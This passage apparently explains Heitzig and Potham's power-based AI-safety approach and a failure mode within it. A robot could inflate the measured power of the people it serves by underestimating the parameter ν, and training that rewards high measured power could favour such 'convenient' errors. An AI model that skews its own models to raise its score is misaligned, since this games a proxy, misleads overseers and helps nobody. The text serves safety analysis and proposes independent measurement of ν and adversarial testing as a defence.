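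The robot can also make a convenient error by underestimating ν. If it lowers its estimate from 0.2 to 0 for someone with a six-item menu, that person's measured power rises from 0.65 bits to 1.1, although nothing has changed for them. A training process that rewarded high measured power could favour this error.

Heitzig and Potham similarly warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world and lead to "wishful thinking". In the 2025 paper, they name ν, π0 and β as particular concerns. The 2026 paper extends the warning to the choice of possible goals and to how finely the model divides up the world.

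One safeguard would be to keep the estimate of ν out of the robot's control. People with no stake in the result could measure ν using tasks whose goals are known, and measure it again when the robot moves to a new setting. The estimate would still rest on assumptions, but the robot couldn't improve its score by changing how it models the people it serves.

Heitzig and Potham call for independent teams to try to break the whole approach, including the models it depends on. They also say tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings are crucial.
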